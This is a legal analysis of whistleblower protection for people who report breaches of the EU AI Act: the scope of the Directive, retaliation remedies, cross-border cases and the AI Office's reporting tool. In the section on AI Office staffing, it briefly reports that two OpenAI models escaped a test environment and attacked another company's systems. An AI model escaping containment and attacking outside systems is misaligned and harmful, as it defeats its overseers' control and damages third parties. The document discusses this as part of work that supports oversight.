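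The origin of the purpose limb supports this narrower view. Its clearest use is in tax, where Article 2 expressly covers arrangements designed to obtain an advantage that defeats the purpose of the applicable law. In its 2024 report, the Commission equates the limb with "cases of abuse of law" and says that its omission from national laws matters particularly for corporate tax. Koivula and Koch also say that the "spirit of the law" is covered, but by this they mean that attempts to get round the letter of the law are reportable. A negotiating table from early 2019, published by the German freedom-of-information platform FragDenStaat (2019), provides a further clue. In its draft first recital, the Directive would enable people to report "breaches of law and threats to the public interest". The adopted first recital has no such sentence, and the definition in Article 5 covers only breaches.

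The wide reading also fits badly with the structure of the AI Act. The legislature deliberately left many AI systems with few duties or none, and Article 1 includes supporting innovation among the Act's purposes. If every harmful use of AI defeated that purpose, the Act's division into prohibited, high-risk and other systems would hardly matter to a whistleblower. Employers would also have no reliable way to know which disclosures of confidential information they had to tolerate.

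The narrower view is more likely to prevail because it follows the wording of Article 5 of the Directive and still gives the purpose limb some effect. The Act's purposes also matter under the unlawfulness limb, because some of the Act's duties are open-ended, such as the duty to provide an "adequate" level of security, and a court will interpret them in light of the aims in Article 1. A concern about public safety can therefore help to show that a company has broken an existing duty, but Article 1 probably cannot create a duty where no relevant one exists.

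Until the Court rules, an engineer who relied on the wide reading could argue that they had reasonable grounds to believe the information fell within the Directive's scope, even if a court later disagreed. The AI Office's own invitation to whistleblowers would support that argument. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), the Office welcomes information on possible violations of the Act "or on any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". A non-lawyer could easily conclude from this wording that the law protects a report about any dangerous activity, although the European Commission's page for the tool refers more cautiously to "harmful practices or other violations" of the Act. Relying on the argument would still be risky, because an authority's willingness to read a report does not bring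 the report within the Directive.

### An evaluation skipped before release

Suppose a laboratory is about to release a model with systemic risk. Three days before the release, a manager cancels the tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of such models to evaluate them to identify and reduce systemic risks. If the cancelled tests were necessary for this, skipping them is an unlawful omission, and an engineer who reports it does not also need to show that it defeats the purpose of the Act's rules.

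If the engineer reports on Friday, the report may concern a potential breach. The cancelled booking and the fixed release date are good reasons to think the breach is very likely. If an outside firm had already run the tests and the manager saw no need to repeat them, the engineer would be wrong about the facts but would keep their protection, provided they had no reason to know about the firm's work. The company might also argue that its other tests satisfied Article 55, which does not mention biological weapons by name. The engineer would only have to show reasonable grounds for their own view, even if they could not win that argument.

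A company can also run a test designed to find nothing, for example by asking only questions it knows the model will refuse, and then record that the evaluation took place. This probably breaches Article 55 directly, because the article requires evaluation that reflects the state of the art. Even if a court accepted that the company had formally complied, the purpose limb would still cover the test because it defeats the purpose of that requirement. If the company backdated the test report, the engineer could separately report an attempt at concealment.

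If the model does not pose systemic risk as the Act defines it, Article 55 does not apply, and the engineer would need to rely on another duty or on the wide reading of the purpose limb.

### A training run split to stay below the threshold

Suppose a company needs 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train a new model, which is above the 10^25 threshold at which the AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities. It performs 0.7 × 10^25, saves the result under one name, and uses it as the starting point for a "second" model that it trains with the remaining 0.5 × 10^25. It records two training runs, each below the threshold.

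This trick probably fails because Article 51 of the Act counts the cumulative computation used to train a model. The second model's total includes the computation used to train the first, which brings it to 1.2 × 10^25. The company must notify the Commission that the model meets the threshold, and failing to do so is an ordinary unlawful omission.

Another company might train two separate models with 0.8 × 10^25 operations each and sell them as one product, with software that sends each question to the model that answers it better. Together they used 1.6 × 10^25 operations, but it is much less clear that they form one model. The purpose limb could decide the matter. If the pair performs like a single model above the threshold, the arrangement may defeat the purpose of the presumption, which is to bring the most capable models to the Commission's attention. An internal message showing that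 the company chose two models to avoid notification would support the second part of the *Emsland-Stärke* test. If the engineers chose the design because it was cheaper to run, there may be no abuse.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, so the company could argue that nothing has escaped the law. But designation depends on the Commission knowing enough about the model, and the company arranged its training so that it would not have to notify anyone. Even on the narrow reading, the purpose limb should cover this conduct. By contrast, a company that simply stops training at 0.9 × 10^25 operations has not abused anything, because companies may stay below a threshold, even to avoid the duties that apply above it.

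### A high-risk system that will break future rules

In the third case, a company sells software for sorting job applications. In December 2026, its directors decide in writing that they will never add the human oversight that the AI Act will require of such systems from 2 December 2027. An employee wants to report the decision now.

The employee can argue that a breach is very likely to occur, because Article 5(2) covers potential breaches and does not expressly require the rule to apply already. The employer can answer that ignoring a rule that does not yet apply is not unlawful, and that the company has almost a year to change its mind. Both arguments have some force, but the employee's gets stronger as the date the rule takes effect approaches, especially if the company has scheduled a release for January 2028 and has done no work on oversight.

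The exemption for systems already on the market when the duties begin makes a future breach harder to predict. If the company launches its software in March 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the predicted breach may never occur. The employee therefore needs evidence about the release date and any planned redesign, as well as the missing oversight.

The purpose limb does not remove this problem. The legislature chose to exempt earlier systems, and a company that genuinely sells its product before the deadline is using the exemption as intended, even though the employee could argue, on the wide reading, that hurrying to market to avoid the safety rules defeats their purpose.

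A sham sale would be different. Suppose the company sells one copy to its own subsidiary on 1 December 2027, without intending anyone to use it, and then claims that every later copy of the same type is exempt. A court might hold that this was not a real placing on the market, in which case the later sales would be unlawful. If the sale met the formal conditions, it would closely resemble sending the potato products across the Swiss border and back, and an employee who knew of the plan would have a strong case that it was a breach under the purpose limb.

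## Who is protected, where, and against what

Article 4 of the Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, covers people in the private or public sector who learned of a breach in a work-related context. They include employees, civil servants, self-employed people, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees, and anyone working under the direction of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. The article also covers former staff for what they learned in the job, and job applicants for what they learned during recruitment, such as an interviewer's remark that the company had skipped a required test.

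### Staff, outside evaluators and helpers

The Directive clearly covers an AI company's own researchers, managers and interns. The status of outsiders is less obvious. AI companies often hire people to attack a model before release and find its faults, a practice called red-teaming. Article 4 covers freelance red-teamers because they are self-employed. It also covers employees of an evaluation firm as workers of that firm. The breaches they discover will usually be the AI company's, but Article 5(2) includes those too. For example, an evaluator who finds that the AI company altered the firm's results before filing them can report the AI company.

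The firm is also protected if the AI company responds by cancelling the firm's contract. Article 4(4) extends the protective measures to legal entities that the reporter owns or works for, and Article 19 lists early termination of a services contract as a form of retaliation. But the firm cannot be the reporting person, because Article 5(7) reserves that status for natural persons. If the firm sends the report on its letterhead without an individual's name, the AI company could argue that no one covered by the Directive made a report. It is safer for the evaluator who made the discovery to sign the report.

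University researchers are a borderline group. Under recital 36 of the directive, reporters are protected because they are economically vulnerable to the person they depend on for work, and "ordinary complainants or citizen bystanders" do not need protection. A researcher who tests an unreleased model under an access agreement depends on the company in this way, since it can withdraw access and end the project. A researcher who finds a fault through an ordinary subscription looks more like a customer.

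Article 4(4) also protects facilitators, who help the reporter confidentially in a work-related context, and colleagues or relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. A colleague who explains a log file to the reporter is a facilitator, but a friend in another industry who proofreads the report probably is not. Koivula and Koch point out that only natural persons can be facilitators, so an organisation that supports whistleblowers is not protected in that role.

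### Retaliation and the remedies for it

Article 19 of the Directive requires Member States to prohibit every form of retaliation, including threats and attempts, and lists fifteen groups of examples. Familiar examples include dismissal, demotion and bad references. An AI company might instead move an engineer off a project or cut their access to the computers they need for their research, which could count as a transfer of duties or unfair treatment. The list also includes blacklisting under an informal agreement across an industry. This could seriously threaten a specialist in training very large models, because few companies do such work.

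The employer can still dismiss a reporter for unrelated reasons, but it may have to prove them in court. Under Article 21(5), the reporter has to establish only that they made a report and suffered a detriment. The court then presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had duly justified grounds. Under the stricter wording of Recital 93, the employer should show that its decision was not linked to the report "in any way". If a company closes a team of twelve evaluators three weeks after one of them reported a breach, board minutes from before the report that show a plan to close the team would be strong evidence for the company. The minutes would be much less convincing if the company quickly rehired the other eleven.

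Confidentiality makes retaliation less likely but can make a retaliation case harder to win. If the company did not know who had reported, it can argue that the report could not have prompted the dismissal. Under recital 90, authorities should give reporters proof that they made an external report. The engineer should keep this proof, along with any sign that managers had guessed who made the report.

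Court cases are slow, so Article 21(6) requires access to interim relief, such as an order that keeps the engineer in their post until judgment. Article 21(8) requires full compensation. According to recital 94, this should cover lost past and future income, legal and medical costs, and pain and suffering. Reinstatement may be the right remedy for a dismissal. According to recital 95, if employers can pay compensation instead of reinstating people, larger organisations may do so systematically. This risk applies to rich AI companies, which could easily afford to pay a critic a few years' salary instead of reinstating them.

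National law sets the details of these remedies. Irish law, for example, limits compensation for unfairly dismissing a whistleblower to five years' pay. An engineer who loses unvested shares worth far more than that could argue that the limit conflicts with the Directive's provision for full compensation. NEIWA (2026), a network of European whistleblowing authorities, told the Commission in April that the Directive's impact has been uneven across Member States, partly because of similar inconsistencies.

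### Documents and trade secrets

A report about an advanced model will often contain confidential information. The immunity in Article 21(2) covers only what the reporter reasonably believes is necessary to reveal a breach, and recital 91 excludes superfluous information. An engineer who reports poor security can attach the internal audit that found it, but should not attach the model's weights, because the AI Office would be unlikely to need them to confirm the problem and sharing them would create a new security risk.

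Under Article 21(3), reporters incur no liability for acquiring the information they report unless the acquisition was a criminal offence in its own right. Recital 92 extends this protection to copying documents in breach of a contract, reading a colleague's emails, and photographing the premises. Hacking remains a matter for national criminal law, and it may be hard to distinguish from reading a colleague's emails in a company where everything is on a shared server. Koivula and Koch suggest photographing a screen with a personal device, because the employer might detect a screenshot, and warn against deleting or improperly removing files.

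Much of this material will be a trade secret. Article 21(7) makes its disclosure lawful under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive if the reporter meets the Whistleblower Directive's conditions. Authorities may use the secret only as far as proper follow-up requires. Article 21(7) does not require the disclosure to serve the public interest, although Koivula and Koch say it must. A similar requirement appears in the Trade Secrets Directive's own exception for people who reveal wrongdoing, who must act in the general public interest.

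### An exit agreement that forbids criticism

Suppose an engineer leaves an AI company in Dublin and signs an exit agreement that permanently forbids them to disclose confidential information or criticise the company. If they break it, they forfeit shares worth €400,000, and any dispute goes to private arbitration in California. Six months later, they report to the AI Office that the company has failed to secure a model with systemic risk, and attach one internal audit.

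The agreement should not stop them. Under Article 24, no agreement, policy or condition of employament can waive or limit the Directive's rights and remedies, and the article expressly includes arbitration agreements made before a dispute. The confidentiality clause fails because the audit was necessary to reveal the breach. The non-disparagement clause fails to the same extent, because Article 21(2) covers "any restriction on disclosure of information". If the company cancels the shares in response to a report, the financial loss makes this retaliation under Article 19.

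The rest of the agreement may still be enforceable. If the engineer tells a podcast that the company's managers are reckless and greedy, the engineer is giving an opinion, not revealing a breach, and the company can rely on the non-disparagement clause as far as ordinary contract law allows. The result is the same if the engineer describes the design of the company's next model, unless the design is part of the breach.

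In 2024, OpenAI faced criticism because departing staff could lose vested equity if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, and it dropped those terms. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the controversy helped convince employees and lawmakers in the United States that AI whistleblowers needed new legislation.

### Whether protection reaches staff outside the Union

Most people who build the most capable models work in the United States or the United Kingdom. The AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, so an engineer in San Francisco can easily witness a breach of EU law. It is much less clear whether the Directive protects that engineer.

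Koivula and Koch write that the professional relationship "must be governed by EU law". On their view, people based in the Union are protected even under a non-EU contract, and people outside it are protected if they have an EU employment contract, regardless of citizenship. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) likewise concludes that an employee in California can use the AI Office's channel but will not receive the Union's protection against retaliation.

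The Directive contains no such rule. It has no article on territory, and recital 37 calls for protection of the "broadest possible range" of people, whether or not they are EU citizens. Article 87 of the AI Act refers simply to persons who report infringements. The trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights suggests that employees of non-EU multinationals could be eligible for protection if they report infringements of EU law in a work-related context. Supporters of this wider view can also argue that the Act is harder to enforce if the people most likely to see a breach are unprotected.

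However, the Directive requires Member States to legislate, and a Member State does not normally regulate dismissals in California. In *Boukhalfa* (1996), which concerned a Belgian woman hired locally by the German embassy in Algiers, the Court of Justice held that EU law can apply to work outside the Union if the employment keeps a sufficiently close link with the Union. The Court relied on her contract's connections with German law. An American hired by a Californian company to work in California has no comparable link, even if the model they train has millions of European users. Koivula and Koch are therefore probably right about the result, but their test is imprecise because the law of a particular country, not "EU law", governs an employment contract.

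*Regulation (EC) No 593/2008*, known as Rome I, determines which country's law applies to an employment contract. Under Article 8, the employer and employee may choose the law, but their choice cannot deprive the employee of mandatory protections in the law that would otherwise apply. That is normally the law of the country where the employee habitually works. An engineer who works from home in Lisbon for a Californian company therefore keeps Portugal's whistleblower protection, even if the contract chooses Californian law. Other EU rules allow the engineer to sue in Portugal, though collecting any compensation may be difficult if the company has no assets in the Union. An engineer who normally works in Dublin and spends four months in San Francisco keeps Irish protection, because a temporary posting does not change the habitual place of work.

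Rome I gives freelancers less protection than employees, because Article 8 covers only employment contracts. If a freelance red-teamer in Berlin accepts a contract under Californian law, that law generally governs the contract. The red-teamer could argue that Germany's whistleblower rules are "overriding mandatory provisions" under Article 9, meaning rules so important to a country's public interests that its courts apply them whatever law otherwise governs the contract. In *Ingmar* (2000), the Court of Justice let a commercial agent working in the United Kingdom, then a Member State, rely on an EU directive's protections against a Californian company, even though Californian law governed their contract. The Court has not decided whether the Whistleblower Directive has the same force.

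### The same report from Dublin, London and San Francisco

Suppose three engineers on the same team, each in a different city, tell the AI Office that their company has failed to properly secure a model with systemic risk. The company identifies them and dismisses all three.

The engineer in Dublin is in the best position. Irish law protects them whatever the choice of law in their contract, and it has a broad category for failures to comply with a legal obligation, so their protection doesn't depend on resolving the doubts about the Directive's Annex. They also benefit from the presumption of retaliation and can ask a court for interim relief.

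The engineer in London cannot rely on the Directive because the United Kingdom has left the Union. The UK kept the EU rule on employment contracts, so British protections apply to someone who habitually works there. *How Does the EU Whistleblowing Directive Affect UK-Based Multinationals?*, by the compliance firm Safecall, notes that the UK has its own framework, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 (PIDA). PIDA protects reports of a failure to comply with a legal obligation, including one under foreign law, if the worker reasonably believes the report is in the public interest. The AI Office is not one of the regulators that British law prescribes for such reports, so the engineer must meet stricter conditions to be protected when reporting to it, for example by raising the matter with the employer first and showing that the later report was reasonable. The engineer also has only seven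 days after a dismissal to apply for interim relief.

The engineer in San Francisco has the weakest claim. California's general whistleblower statute protects reports of breaches of federal, state or local law, but not of EU law. The state's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but only if they report a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. In its guide to good legislation, AIWI considers wording like SB 53's a weaker standard and prefers New York's protection for reports of dangers to public health and safety. The engineer would have been safer sending the same facts to the Attorney General as well.

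Federal law offers some other routes. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of listed companies whose disclosures involve fraud on shareholders or breaches of securities rules. AIWI also points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which applies if the company materially misled its shareholders but requires a separate procedure. Congress could close much of the gap by passing the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It was still a bill in July 2026, when Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues proposed amendments to it in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026). If the employer has signed the Code of Practice, the engineer can also point to the employer's promise not to retaliate, though this is not the same as a right to sue.

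### Reports made before 2 August 2026

The Commission opened its reporting tool in November 2025, more than eight months before Article 87 began to apply. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission's warning that there was "currently" no protection against retaliation for breaking a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the Act. Until Article 87 applied, confidentiality was the main safeguard (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026).

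If an engineer reported a breach in March 2026, and the company found out and dismissed them in October, the company can argue that Article 87 covers only reports made since 2 August. Article 6 of the Directive supports this, because it requires the reporter to have had reasonable grounds, when they reported, to believe that the information was within the Directive's scope. The information was outside that scope in March, and the Commission had said so publicly.

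The engineer would answer that the law prohibits retaliation, and the retaliation happened in October. Under settled case law of the Court of Justice, a new rule generally applies at once to the future effects of a situation that arose under the old one. The company knew by October that it could not punish people for reporting AI Act infringements, so applying the rule would not upset any legitimate expectation. This argument is plausible, but Article 6 is an obstacle to it, and no court has decided the point.

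The engineer might also argue that they reasonably thought the Directive already covered the report. AIWI argued in 2025 that the AI Act is a product safety law, so the Directive applied to it from the start. The Annex does not support this reading, but a non-lawyer could have believed it. The engineer's argument would be stronger if the facts also involved something the Directive covered all along, such as a leak of personal data.

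People who reported early and still have their jobs can reduce the risk by reporting again. If the breach continues or they have new information, a new report protects them under the Directive from then on. The breach can predate August 2026. A report made now about a security failure in November 2025 concerns an infringement, because the duties on general-purpose models already applied then.

If the engineer were dismissed in May 2026, however, the retaliation would be complete before the protection began. The engineer would have to rely on another entry in the Directive's Annex or on a broader national law, such as Ireland's.

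### Going public

Article 15 protects public disclosure only if an external report has failed, the danger is imminent or manifest, or an external report would be risky or futile. Under Recital 45, public disclosure includes disclosure to elected officials, trade unions and civil society organisations as well as the media, so an engineer who writes privately to a member of parliament may have to meet these conditions.

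An authority can act appropriately without agreeing with the reporter. Recital 79 calls for objective criteria and accepts that closing a clearly minor case can be appropriate. Suppose the engineer reports a missing document on 1 September 2026 and the authority decides in November that the omission was trivial. The engineer cannot go public merely because they disagree. If the authority had not replied by early December, the three-month limit would normally have passed, unless it had good reason to take six months.

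It is unclear whether an unanswered report to the AI Office permits public disclosure. The time limit in Article 15 is part of the rules on external reports, which Article 5 defines as reports to national authorities. But Article 6(4) treats people who report to a Union body like external reporters, which suggests that disclosure should be permitted. A court would probably accept this, since the opposite result would penalise people for using the Commission's own channel. An engineer who expects to go public could avoid the doubt by also reporting to a national authority.

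The danger exception may protect someone who goes public when a release is only days away. If a company has skipped required tests and an engineer has evidence that the model gives usable instructions for making a biological weapon, there is a good case that the danger is imminent and the damage irreversible. The engineer should still publish only what is necessary to reveal the breach, which would not include the instructions. Koivula and Koch warn that Member States have implemented the public route differently and that many people see it as a last resort. Article 15(2) also leaves room for separate national rules on direct disclosures to the press, which may be more generous.

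### National security and classified information

Under Article 3(2), the Directive does not affect Member States' responsibility for national security or their power to protect essential security interests. In particular, it excludes reports about defence or security procurement unless the relevant EU acts cover them. Article 3(3) preserves the rules on classified information. The immunity for disclosures in Article 21(2) is subject to both Article 3(2) and Article 3(3). The AI Act itself excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a fault in such a system will usually not be a breach of the Act.

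These exclusions do not cover everything a defence supplier does. If a company sells a general-purpose model to both the public and a defence ministry, an engineer can report that it skipped the safety tests the Act requires for the public model, even though soldiers use the same model. If the engineer attaches the ministry's classified plans for using it, the Directive gives no immunity for that disclosure. A company's test results do not become classified because the company stamps them "secret"; the classification has to come from the state's rules. An engineer who is unsure whether a document is classified can describe the missing tests and leave the document out.

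## The AI Office's reporting channel

The AI Act Whistleblower Tool is a secure website for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act to the AI Office. The Commission opened it on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025).

The European Commission invites reports from people professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose AI models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Creatives Unite quotes the Commission as including former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and board members. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a summary by Latvia's central bank, adds that the whistleblower tool also takes reports about deployers that the AI Office supervises. The suspected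 breach may concern prohibited practices, transparency, high-risk systems or general-purpose models.

The AI Office is always the right regulator for a concern about a general-purpose model. For an AI system, the right regulator depends on who built the system and where it runs.

### Which AI systems the AI Office supervises

As adopted in 2024, Article 75 of the AI Act gave the AI Office power over a system only if the same provider had developed both the system and the general-purpose model it was built on. A technology group could fall outside this rule because one subsidiary trained the model and another sold the product. The EU's Digital Omnibus extended the rule to such groups, and the change has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

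The AI Office supervises AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, even if they run on another company's model or on no general-purpose model at all. An employee who works on ranking posts at a large social network can therefore report to the AI Office. Under recital 32 of the Omnibus, the first point of entry for these systems is the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already requires, so the Office may not begin with the AI Act.

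As exceptions, national authorities supervise some systems even though the provider also built the model, including certain systems provided by police forces, border agencies and financial institutions. None of these exceptions applies to systems inside very large platforms. National authorities also supervise most deployers. If a hospital uses an AI laboratory's chatbot in a way the Act forbids, a nurse who wants to report the hospital should go to the national authority, although the AI Office supervises the laboratory for the chatbot itself.

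Reporting to the wrong regulator should only cause a delay. According to AIWI, the AI Office refers cases outside its remit to national channels, and it needs the whistleblower's consent before it shares identifying information with third parties.

### One report from submission to a fine

Suppose an engineer at a laboratory in Munich anonymously sends a report on Monday 1 February 2027. An internal audit has found that forty contractors can download the weights of the company's newest model, a model with systemic risk, and managers have refused to restrict access. The engineer attaches the audit and cites Article 55.

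Three dedicated members of staff receive all reports, according to AIWI. Pingen writes that the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days, states within fourteen working days whether it is competent, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Counting from submission, the engineer should have an acknowledgement by 10 February, a decision on competence by 19 February and feedback by early May. Seven working days for acknowledgement is slightly longer than the Directive's seven days, although AIWI gives the AI Office's limit as seven days.

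The engineer needs to keep checking the tool's inbox, because the AI Office can use it to ask further questions without learning who they are. They should also tell the Office how many people have seen the audit. If only five people have a copy and the Office quotes it in a question to the company, the company could narrow its suspects to those five.

The Commission has exposed an informant before. In 1973 Stanley Adams, an executive at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, told the Commission about the company's breaches of competition law. Commission officials later gave Roche copies of documents that allowed it to identify Adams, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the Court of Justice held the Community liable for half of the damage. It attributed the other half to Adams's negligence, partly because he had not warned the Commission that the documents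 could identify him.

Once the AI Office has accepted the Munich report, it will probably start by talking to the laboratory. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. The engineer may therefore see no action for some time.

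**Request for information.** Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission may demand the documents required by Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It does not need to suspect a breach first, so even a report with little evidence can prompt a request. The Commission must state its purpose and legal basis, but it need not reveal that anyone made a report. It could ask for every security audit from the past two years and so obtain the engineer's document from the company itself. If the company leaves that audit out, it risks a fine for an incomplete answer, and the engineer will know that the audit is missing.

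**Evaluation of the model.** Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or if it is investigating systemic risks. It must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the Member States. It can then demand access to the model, including its source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests. Testing would help more with a concern about what the model can do than with the Munich report, because testers cannot tell from a model's answers who can copy its weights. Articles 91 to 93 also give officials no right to enter the laboratory, although they can do so when they investigate a system. In a security case, an insider's documents may therefore be the AI Office's best evidence.

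Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure, and a provider that ignores a request can be fined. The first is compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which do not include the security duty in Article 55. The second is mitigation of a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The third is to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. On this wording, the Commission cannot simply order a provider to comply with Article 55. It would have to evaluate the model first, accept a binding commitment from the provider, take the drastic step of restricting the model, or impose a fine. In practice, the threat of a restriction or a fine may be enough to make a provider fix its access controls.

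The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and the managers' written refusal to act on the audit would be strong evidence of intent. Before deciding, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The company can then ask the Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine.

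If the report had concerned the company's chatbot as a system, the AI Office would have followed the new Articles 75a to 75d. The Office needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before it can open a formal investigation. It can use its powers earlier than that, either on its own initiative or after a complaint under Article 85. The Omnibus does not mention whistleblower reports in these articles, but if the Office acted on one, it would count as acting on its own initiative.

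These articles also let the company see the case file, except for confidential information. The AI Office may, however, disclose any confidential information it needs to prove an infringement. An engineer is therefore most at risk of exposure when their document is the only proof, and much less at risk when their report leads officials to other evidence.

### Whether a national authority is the safer choice

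Article 6(4) of the Directive gives people who report to the AI Office the same protection as people who report to a national authority. Without this provision, a report to the AI Office would fit none of the Directive's three routes, and an employer could treat it as an ordinary leak.

Some advisers still regard national authorities as the better protected route, and there are good legal reasons for that view. Article 6(4) governs what the employer may do to the reporter but not how the Union body that receives the report must act. The Directive's rules on confidentiality, follow-up and feedback require Member States to regulate their own authorities, and Article 23 requires penalties for people who reveal a reporter's identity. The AI Office follows similar standards because it has promised to. AIWI calls this promise unprecedented for an EU-level body, but it advised on the channel's policies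 and says it cannot verify the protections in practice. If the AI Office broke its promise, the engineer would have to seek damages from the Union, as Adams did.

Unlike the AI Office, national authorities also have a duty to help reporters in a later dispute. Under Article 20 of the Directive, reporters should have effective assistance from competent authorities in dealing with the bodies that protect them against retaliation. Where national law allows, this includes a certificate that the reporter qualifies for protection.

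In a dismissal claim, however, the difference may be small. Like the rest of the Directive, Article 6(4) must be transposed into national law, and Germany and France have both done this. Section 33 of the German whistleblower law extends protection to people who report to Union bodies, and the French Sapin II law lists competent Union institutions among the recipients of external reports. The national route is also less reliable for anonymous reporters, because Article 6(2) lets each Member State decide whether its authorities must accept anonymous reports. The AI Office accepts them, and under Article 6(3) an anonymous reporter whom the company later identifies still qualifies for protection.

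The advice is most useful for reports about AI systems that national authorities supervise. For a general-purpose model, a national office can do little except pass the report to Brussels, which takes time and means more people read it. The Munich engineer would do better to use the AI Office's tool, and send a copy to the German reporting office only if they expect the company to identify them or think they may have to go public.

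### The other routes to the AI Office

The AI Office can also learn of a problem in three other ways, none of which suits an employee who needs to stay anonymous.

| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whistleblower Tool | People with a professional connection to the company | General-purpose models and the systems the AI Office supervises | Yes, if the reporter wishes |
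| Complaint tool (Article 85) | Any person or organisation | Systems the AI Office supervises, but not the duties in Articles 53 to 55 | No |
| Downstream providers' channel (Article 89) | Companies that build a system on a general-purpose model | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 by the model's provider | No |
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel | General-purpose models that may pose a concrete risk at Union level or meet the conditions for systemic risk | Not applicable |

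The complaint tool is the easiest to confuse with the Whistleblower Tool. According to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, complainants must identify themselves and give contact details. If the Munich engineer used it, they would reveal their name and then learn that the form does not cover Article 55. They should still be legally protected, because Article 6(4) does not require a particular form. The complaint tool is better suited to a customer or a campaign group. The text of Article 85 in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* requires authorities to take complaints into account in their market surveillance but sets no deadline for a reply.

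Downstream providers are companies that build products on a general-purpose model, such as a start-up whose tutoring app runs on a laboratory's model. If the start-up discovers that the laboratory's technical documentation is false, it can send the AI Office a signed and reasoned complaint, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. If the start-up hesitates because its product depends on the laboratory, one of its employees could try the Whistleblower Tool instead. AIWI reads the tool's conditions as covering, like the Directive, anyone who learned of the practice in a professional context.

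The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can alert the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The Commission may then use its powers to request information or evaluate the model. An alert does not have to allege a breach, so the panel could report a danger that no duty in the Act covers. But an alert needs the support of a majority of the members, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled, according to the copy of the panel's rules in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*.

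An engineer cannot issue an alert, and writing privately to a panel member would be risky. The members are outside experts, so it is doubtful whether such a message counts as a report to a Union body under Article 6(4). The engineer would be safer sending the information through the Whistleblower Tool and asking the AI Office to show it to the panel.

### Staff and the first requests

Reports to the AI Office achieve little if it lacks the staff to investigate them. Stan (2026) reported on 28 July 2026, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, that the unit about to gain the new powers over models had 36 people. Days earlier, two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked another company's systems. The Digital Omnibus requires the AI Office to have adequate resources, and its recital 29 calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Both are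 subject to the EU's budgetary procedure, so neither guarantees any posts.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its new powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The documents were titled "Simple request for information". In the Omnibus's rules on AI systems, that term means a request a company may decline to answer. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models, however, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply.

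These requests make the Whistleblower Tool more useful because each provider that answers gives the AI Office a written account of its practices, and an insider who has seen the answer can point out any false statements. It is less clear from the requests whether the Office can handle a contested case, since sending questions to many companies takes far fewer people than testing a frontier model or defending a large fine in court. Several serious reports in the same month could occupy much of a 36-person unit.

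### What thirty earlier cases suggest

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied past whistleblowers to work out how a regulator should design a programme for AI. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each case, they used interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields, such as the person's job, motives and treatment. They could not always tell whether a whistleblower had suffered retaliation, so they gave a range of 57% to 67%.

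At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, often alongside others. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43% to 57%. At least 43% had worried about retaliation, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report. Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% had reported outside it by their last report.

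The sample is small, 73% of the cases are American, and it contains only famous people whose reports got through. Beri and Baker discuss most of these limits, and warn that the focus on famous people probably explains why only four of the 30 sought anonymity, since people who stay anonymous rarely become well known. The study therefore cannot show how often whistleblowers are ignored, or what separates those who report from those who keep quiet. Its findings are more useful for understanding what insiders worry about than for predicting what will happen at AI companies.

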